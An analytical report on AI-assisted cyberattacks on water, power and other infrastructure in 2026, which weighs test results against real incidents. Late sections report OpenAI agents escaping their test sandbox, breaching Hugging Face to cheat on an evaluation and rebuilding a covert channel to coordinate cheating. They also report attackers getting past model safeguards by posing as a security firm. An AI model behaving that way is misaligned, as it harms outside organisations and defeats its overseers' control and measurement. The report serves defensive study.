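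In late July 2026, attackers struck many small water systems within a few days. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026) reported that the attack affected technology at more than 30 systems in Minnesota. The FBI's 30 July alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), reported loss of water pressure and flooding among victims. Low pressure is a health concern because it could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

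OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) describes outages in New Jersey and Michigan, and a brief boil-water notice in Clayton County, near Atlanta, after a pump station failed overnight. The FBI had by then confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. CPO Magazine later counted over 100 affected water systems and reported that the attack had not made the water unsafe. Cybersecurity Dive describes the disruptions as temporary and says operators avoided more catastrophic effects.

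Less is known about the British case. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) relays the Sunday Telegraph's report that an attack in July shut down a power plant for four days. The government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system was never at risk. Help Net Security describes the site as a gas-turbine plant.

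SecurityWeek notes that the news did not appear until 22 August, that official bodies such as the NCSC had said almost nothing, and that other newspapers largely repeated the Telegraph's account. The published reports do not establish whether the attackers manipulated the turbine's controls or the owner shut the plant down as a precaution, as Colonial did with its pipeline. The case is therefore good evidence that a cyberattack can stop a small plant for days, but it offers little evidence about what skills the attackers needed.

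### Whether the attackers needed process knowledge

These attacks help test the claim that would-be saboteurs are held back by a lack of process knowledge. The attackers apparently needed very little of it to cause a short stoppage at a small site. CPO Magazine reports that in the July attacks CISA saw intruders lock operators out of PLCs and disconnect the devices. An intruder can do either without knowing what the PLC controls.

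Kurt Gaudette, who heads intelligence at Dragos, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the attacks in March and in Minnesota both hit small utilities with internet-exposed controllers and default passwords. He called such targets "very low-hanging fruit". Similar attacks happened before AI agents could have helped much. The FBI said that attackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 devices in a campaign that began in November 2023. One was at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where the attack caused no major disruption.

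Attackers who don't understand a plant can't easily choose how much harm they cause. According to the FBI's July alert, the effects depended on the kind of PLC, whether it controlled equipment or only monitored it, the function it supported, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Disabling a PLC that reports a tank's level might be a nuisance, while disabling one that runs a pump might leave a town without water pressure. An attacker who hits enough sites will cause some serious effects by chance. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to frighten people, which Ryan Whelan of the consulting firm Accenture suspects was part of the motive in July.

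The Iranian-affiliated group's most dangerous changes required more knowledge. To disable an alarm while keeping the equipment running, someone had to understand which part of the program did what. The group did not need this knowledge before the attack, because the PLC's program contains much of it, such as when a pump should start and which readings should trigger a shutdown. Once the attackers had copied the program, they could study it on their own computers for as long as they liked.

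AI could provide uplift here by explaining a stolen program to someone without engineering training. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* quotes the Gartner analyst Katell Thielemann, who worries that hacktivists can use AI to learn about control loops from public manuals and technical drawings. The same article reports Dragos' finding that several attack groups are already studying those loops inside victims' networks. In Dragos' view, this removes "the last practical barrier" between having access and causing physical harm.

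An attack in Poland suggests that other barriers remain. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) describes how Russian attackers struck more than 30 small wind and solar sites on 29 December 2025, along with a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The attackers had been inside the networks for months and had administrative control of the firewalls at the wind and solar sites. They erased or corrupted the software in many control devices, but the power and heat stayed on.

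The Polish computer emergency team concluded that losing all the wind and solar sites at once would not have affected the national grid, because together they produced too little power. The attackers knew how to destroy the devices but had not reached enough generating capacity to cause a blackout. This fits GovAI's argument that the number of targets is a major obstacle to an attack on a whole grid.

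The Polish case also shows how attackers could cause lasting harm with little knowledge of the industrial process, by leaving controllers unable to start. The plant then needs replacements, and many plants run equipment so old that its maker no longer sells it. Ginter and colleagues warn that a site could stand idle for weeks or months while engineers install and test a modern substitute. Claude's accident in Forescout's experiment suggests that destroying a controller may also take little skill.

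ZionSiphon, another piece of malware, failed before it could deliver its payload, the part meant to do the harm, so it never tested how well its makers understood the process they were attacking.

Process knowledge therefore matters most for covert or carefully chosen changes to a process. An attacker who only wants to interrupt small, exposed sites is limited mainly by the number of such sites and how quickly their staff can restore operations.

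### Extortion and public services

The best-documented use of AI against hospitals and emergency services was extortion. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal demanded ransoms, some of more than $500,000.

Besides helping with the intrusions, Claude analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand and drafted the ransom notes. But the criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting the victims' computers, and Anthropic did not report that any hospital or emergency service had stopped working. AI can therefore contribute a great deal to the impact stage of an extortion without contributing to disruption.

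The Mexican campaign followed the same pattern, with large thefts from public bodies and no reported stoppage. So did the known campaigns that used ARTEX. Theft may suit attackers who rely on AI, because a model can quickly sort stolen files and estimate their value, and the attacker doesn't have to defeat the victim's backups. AI-assisted ransomware may also have stopped services without anyone discovering that AI was involved.

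Ransomware is still the usual way criminals stop physical operations. In 2025 an apparent ransomware attack closed Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for more than a month. According to Ginter and colleagues, the company put its direct recovery costs at $258 million, and the estimated loss to the British economy was about $2.5 billion. In the same year ransomware disabled check-in software made by Collins Aerospace, and some airports had flight cancellations or delays for up to 16 days.

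Both disruptions lasted far longer than the four days at the British power plant. Ginter and colleagues do not mention AI in their accounts of either one. The two cases show how much disruption an attacker can cause without interfering with a physical process, particularly when many organisations depend on one supplier.

Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington told TechTarget that organised criminals usually avoid causing physical harm because hurting innocent people is bad for business. This restraint may protect a pipeline from deliberate sabotage, but it offers less protection against ordinary ransomware. A criminal who encrypts a hospital's records may endanger patients even if they only want a ransom.

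### A baseline count of physical effects

Ginter and colleagues found 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protection for industrial networks and produced the report with ICS STRIVE, a public database of industrial incidents. They publish the full list of cases, so others can check it.

The count includes only deliberate, publicly disclosed attacks that had a physical effect, such as lost production, damaged equipment or injury. It covers manufacturing, transport, building automation, heavy industry and industrial infrastructure. Attacks that reached only office IT are included if physical work stopped or slowed. The count leaves out hospitals and telephone networks, so it can't serve as a baseline for all public services. It also leaves out the Polish attack, because power and heat were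 still supplied.

Only seven of the 57 attacks were in oil and gas, water, electric power, or metals and mining, and another 14 were in transport. Attacks by states and hacktivists doubled to 14, including two simple attacks on internet-exposed controls, in which hacktivists opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam and briefly stopped a small Polish hydroelectric plant. Most of the other attacks involved ransomware.

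The drop from 76 to 57 is weak evidence of improvement. If such attacks happened independently and at a constant rate, a difference this large between two years would arise by chance about one time in ten. In *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, Peterson (2026), a specialist in industrial security, regards the number as still very small and largely unchanged since 2022. Peterson also credits the company with leading its report on a decrease, which few security vendors would do.

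In *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, Ginter gives several reasons for the decline. Police had disrupted some ransomware groups, a major supplier of criminal services disappeared in mid-2025, and victims may have become less willing to disclose attacks. He expects the numbers to rise again because these effects are unlikely to last.

The annual count is too small to show a modest effect of AI. Ten more attacks than in 2025 would be an increase of nearly a fifth, but would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A large increase would stand out, but its cause would still have to be established. The July attacks on US water utilities could raise the 2026 total considerably, depending on how many had physical effects and whether researchers count them as one campaign or separate attacks.

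Counts that include attacks without physical effects are much larger. TrendAI's *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown* cites the NCSC's figure of more than 200 incidents in a year affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, three quarters of them linked to hostile states. This figure differs in scope from Ginter and colleagues' count, but the comparison suggests that most such intrusions either never reach a physical process or don't disrupt it.

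### Why attribution to AI is difficult

A disabled PLC looks much the same whether a person, a script or an AI agent disabled it. Evidence of AI use is usually on the attacker's computers or in an AI company's records. Investigators could describe Claude's part in the Monterrey intrusion because they obtained the attacker's files. Without those files, Dragos might have seen only a series of failed logins to a gateway.

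Victims often publish too little for outsiders to work out what happened. For 65 percent of the 2025 attacks, Ginter and colleagues could not tell how the intrusion had led to the physical effect. In earlier years they could usually tell whether the cause was damage to OT, a precautionary shutdown or the failure of an office system that the plant depended on, but they have stopped tracking these causes. Ginter suspects that companies publish only what the law requires because they fear lawsuits if something they disclose later proves wrong.

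AI's role in an attack could easily go unnoticed. If AI had been decisive in one in ten of the 57 attacks, for example, that would be about six cases, and only about two of them would be reported in enough detail to explain how operations stopped. The lack of a publicly confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

Iran's war with the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February, is an obvious explanation for the increase in attacks on US utilities in 2026, so it would also be wrong to assume that AI was behind them. The FBI's advisory links the Iranian-affiliated campaign to the war, and the attackers' methods resemble those of 2023.

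Finding AI-written code on an attacker's computer would not show whether AI provided uplift either. Many programmers, including hackers, now use AI, and an attacker might use a model only to translate a message or tidy up a script that already worked. In attacks that relied on exposed controllers and default passwords, AI may well have made little difference.

Evidence would be stronger if an attacker did something it previously couldn't do. The Iranian-affiliated campaign may be an example, because by July the agencies had seen it target PLCs from three manufacturers. AI could help a group expand quickly to other manufacturers' equipment. But the attackers also used the manufacturers' own programming software, which is designed to make the equipment usable, and state-backed hackers have had years to learn it.

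## What stands between test results and real damage

By December 2026, AI agents had taken over a hardened test network and held simulated industrial processes in harmful states, but no public case showed AI stopping an essential service. Investigators may have missed AI's part in some attacks. Other possible explanations are that attackers lack the most capable models, that defenders catch them in time, that people able to cause damage don't want to, and that plants withstand attacks and recover quickly.

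### Restricted access

Developers do not sell the strongest models in the form that evaluators test. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. The 2025 edition reserves this level for models that could, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The designation is a judgement about ability that OpenAI uses to decide on safeguards, and it doesn't mean that anyone has used the model for an attack.

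OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users and developers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while more capable versions go to customers that OpenAI selects. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces OpenAI's announcement of one such model, GPT-6 Cyber, which security teams at companies such as Mozilla and Cisco were already using in November. Anthropic had similarly given Mythos Preview to 13 large US firms in April under Project Glasswing. Restricting access in this way is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have the same abilities.

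Restricted access explains the gap between test results and real damage fairly well. The attackers whose tools investigators have recovered mostly used older or weaker models than those that did best in tests. Evaluators also tend to switch off the safeguards that an ordinary subscriber would face, as the British institute and its US counterpart did for their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

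Safeguards work only if the model or its developer detects an attack. The espionage group GTG-1002 got Claude's help by posing as a security firm. An attacker can also avoid the developer by downloading an open-weight model.

### The open-weight lag

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI compared the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its cyber ranges, including ten runs on The Last Ones.

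| Test | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the range therefore falls outside the headline estimate.

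The lag matters because a developer can't withdraw a model once anyone can download it. The developer also can't monitor or ban users, and they can remove the model's safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over Zero Energy, dates from mid-November 2026. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, a downloadable model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-June 2027. With the older lag of 6 to 10 months, that would happen between mid-May and mid-September.

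AISI itself gives reasons to doubt such forecasts. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and open-weight developers may not be able to repeat those jumps as quickly. AISI also used few ranges and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. However, AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

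A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind closed models could complete tasks only about 36 to 55 percent as long as theirs. If progress on closed models sped up, this difference would grow even if the lag stayed the same.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on 16 July, with download to follow later that month, provides an early check. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It averaged 17 steps, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 16 in February. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. But on 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw into a working attack, it never managed to run its own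 code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

Later results also depend on the task. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the same model refused none of Irregular's 13 multistage scenarios and completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten scenarios.

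The difference is much smaller in some other tests. The evaluation company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax, citing Wired, reported that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81 percent of the objectives and a DeepSeek model met 73 percent. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek's model and $17–46 with OpenAI's.

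Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws planted in web applications, more than any closed model. The Israeli security company A Security ran the test with its own four-agent system, which may have suited some models better than others.

Restricted access may therefore explain why criminals have not repeated the Zero Energy result. It can't explain why they have not shut down more poorly protected services, because attackers using ARTEX have already broken into many networks with cheap open-weight models.

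### Detection and response

Nobody investigated alarms on Zero Energy, but a well-run company has staff who do. Past industrial attacks left such staff plenty of time to investigate. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) describes a study by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory of 27 publicly disclosed incidents between 2000 and 2022. On average, the attackers spent 185 days in the preparatory phase and left 430 traces, 205 of them easy to notice.

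That is about one easily noticed trace a day. If an agent left the same 205 traces in 15.4 hours, the median time for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, it would leave about 13 an hour. Automated monitoring might detect such an intrusion sooner, but people would have far less time to respond. SANS Institute reports that intrusions into industrial networks with sound architecture were slower, easier to notice and easier to manage, so good network design can give defenders some of that time back.

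In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke through the defences of a real company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay based on early accounts, the agents escaped their isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw, raised their permissions and moved between systems. They then took information from Hugging Face that helped them cheat on the test.

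According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. The breach is good evidence that agents can link the stages of an attack against a working company that has real staff and no route planted by a test designer. The attack was detected in time to be investigated, but too late to prevent the breach.

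The breach occurred when OpenAI's staff wanted to measure the agents, and the agents attacked another company to get a better score. This was not misuse, because nobody directed the agents towards harm. CSIS describes it as a combination of dangerous ability and misalignment, meaning that a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. The case does not measure uplift because nobody's criminal skill increased, and the agents did not have to disrupt a service.

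One timeline that CSIS cites makes detection look less reliable. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had found agents using shared systems to coordinate and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training without addressing the cause of the problem, and within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel.

Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device* (2026) reports a SANS survey of industrial operators in which only 18 percent were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. Another 55 percent were somewhat confident. The survey also found that 58 percent said they had seen malicious software that adapts to avoid detection in operational technology (OT). Some of those answers are probably guesses, since a company that can't reliably detect such software can't be sure whether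 it has seen it.

Another SANS survey suggests that detection became slower in 2026, but the evidence is weak. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that organisations caught 41 percent of industrial incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in 2025, but *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) gives 49 percent for that year. If each figure covers every organisation that reported an incident, about 73 in 2025 and 237 in 2026, a difference between 49 and 41 percent would arise by chance about one time in four. Even detection within 24 hours is too slow for the fastest ARTEX intrusions, which took less than three hours.

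Some victims never learn how far an intruder got. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) describes an intrusion at a US utility in May 2025, where attackers stole login data and used it to move through the network. Investigators had too few records from the neighbouring networks to tell whether the attackers had moved towards the operational technology (OT) systems. Detection may have stopped some attacks, but a lack of reported damage is poor evidence that it did.

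### What attackers want

Criminals mostly want money, a motive that discourages sabotage but not ransomware. Robert Lee of Dragos told Help Net Security that ransomware groups were causing more outages lasting several days, and that companies underestimate this risk because they see ransomware as "just IT".

Fear of retaliation probably restrains states from attacking, as GovAI and Forrester's Paddy Harrington, speaking to TechTarget, have both argued. But states can still prepare attacks. Dragos tracks 26 groups that target industrial systems and says they increasingly divide the work, with some specialising in gaining access and handing it to others. It believes the people behind these groups "are being told to prepare to act".

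A state's motives can change faster than a utility can replace its equipment. Iran-affiliated attackers were disrupting US controllers within weeks of the start of the war, so a risk estimate based on past restraint continuing would soon have been wrong.

Hacktivists and terrorists have less to lose but usually less skill, so AI could make them more dangerous without changing anyone's motives.

Rare equipment also used to discourage attackers. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint says there may be only a dozen copies of some industrial systems in the world. Few attackers would have spent months studying a system they could attack only once. Wieczorek estimates that AI reduces the effort to "$3 and three minutes". He has a commercial interest in making the threat sound serious, and Forescout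 spent over $500 on model fees for just the last stage of adapting one exploit. Even so, rare equipment is less likely to deter someone with a grudge against one town, who doesn't need a method that works anywhere else.

Motive is also the hardest of these explanations to test, because from outside, an attacker who has access and chooses not to use it looks the same as one who doesn't know how to use it.

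### Safety systems and recovery

Many hazardous plants have an independent safety system, with its own sensors and controller, which shuts the process down when conditions become dangerous. An intruder who controls an ordinary PLC can't switch off the safety system if the two are properly separate. But separation can fail. In 2017 attackers put malicious software called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and the controllers shut the plant down.

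A safety shutdown prevents an explosion or a ruined machine, but it also stops production. An attacker who wants to interrupt a service may therefore succeed by triggering a safety system that works correctly. The length of the outage then depends on recovery.

Staff can sometimes keep a plant running by hand, as Norsk Hydro's did. They may have to read gauges on site and open valves themselves, which takes more people than running the plant from a control room. To restore automatic operation, engineers need working controllers and clean copies of the programs. If the only copy of a program was on the controller the attacker erased, a spare controller is of little use.

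The best-known figure on manual operation is that only 15 percent of organisations could fully sustain it beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, found it in a November report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. The coalition had taken it from SANS's 2026 survey of 696 practitioners. Help Net Security gives the fuller result, for safe production without central control systems:

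| Able to continue manually for more than 48 hours | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fully | 15% |
| Partly | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |
| Remaining respondents | 11% |

The figure is genuine, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) also reports it. Because 40 percent of respondents did not know whether their organisations could fully continue, the share that could lies between 15 and 55 percent, assuming every definite answer was right. The figure therefore does not mean that 85 percent of plants would stop. Respondents were also judging their own organisations and were not a random sample of the world's plants.

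This uncertainty is a weakness, because a plant that had practised manual operation would know the answer. Every industrial security chief in a smaller SANS sample expected their plant to keep running if attackers took over its office IT. Yet only 58 percent of them said their industrial exercises must include plant managers and frontline staff. In 2023, the SANS Institute found that 56 percent of organisations had a documented and practised plan for reduced or manual operation. That is consistent with the 15 percent, since a plan may cover only a few hours.

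Forty-eight hours may not be long enough for recovery. In SANS's 2025 survey, at least 55 percent of industrial incidents took two days or more to fix after containment, and 19 percent took over a month. Only 40 percent of incidents disrupted operations, so many of these plants kept running during the repairs. In 2026, 27 percent of respondents thought they could restore their most critical facility within a day. The share was 46 percent among those that include industrial systems in their recovery plans and test the plans every year. Better-prepared organisations probably do recover faster, but the last two figures are expectations rather than measured recovery times.

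Engineering explains well why many attacks cause only short or local disruption. It explains the absence of any disruption much less well, because a plant that recovers in two days has still been disrupted.

### AI for defenders and the problem of old equipment

Defenders have gained from AI too, especially in finding flaws. A post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a study of the 13 firms that received Mythos Preview. They disclosed about 120 percent more flaws compared with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access. The increase was about 40 percent when the comparison was with 26 large non-Chinese firms. The smaller figure is probably closer to the model's effect because these 26 firms are more like the participants, although Anthropic chose who took part.

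AI can also speed up an investigation. According to CSIS, Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences developed against one attack can protect against millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that hospitals can't change tactics in a week, as ransomware groups can.

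Industrial operators have been slower to benefit. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports on a survey, partly funded by the company, in which 7.9 percent of respondents had deployed AI for several OT security functions. In SANS's survey on AI, respondents blamed a lack of skills and doubts about trusting the technology.

Even a flaw that AI finds and fixes in minutes remains dangerous until someone installs the fix. In a plant, installing it may require stopping the process and checking that everything still works. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports that 42 percent of more than 1,600 leaders called equipment that can't be patched their biggest security risk. In another vendor's survey, TXOne Networks' *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report*,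 only 24 percent of organisations got updates onto more than 90 percent of their equipment.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it reveals the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000. The browser's users only had to wait for the next release, whereas some industrial plants go years without updating or never update. For now, faster discovery of flaws probably helps software companies more than operators of old industrial equipment.

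### What agencies advise

The NSA and partner agencies advise operators to adopt AI in operational technology (OT) only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. They recommend sending plant data out to a separate AI system, keeping a person involved in critical decisions, and adding fail-safes to limit the damage if the AI is wrong. In guidance quoted by CyberScoop, they write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions.

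This advice matters because some operators have already connected AI to their controls. SANS found that 26 percent of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, and another 26 percent of respondents did not know whether theirs could. An attacker who captured such a connection might not need any other route to a PLC. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends putting checks between the AI and the controller to reject unsafe values, limit sudden changes and require a person to approve anything related to safety.

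SANS advises operators to test their recovery plans at least once a year with the people who would run the plant by hand, and to identify the employees and suppliers they can't do without. In its 2026 survey, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay or seriously endanger their response.

John Strand, who owns the testing company Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the industry coalition's similar advice was good but 15 or 20 years late. Many old systems are hard to replace, and some can't be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. An operator that takes such a system offline to protect it may interrupt the same service an attacker would have stopped.
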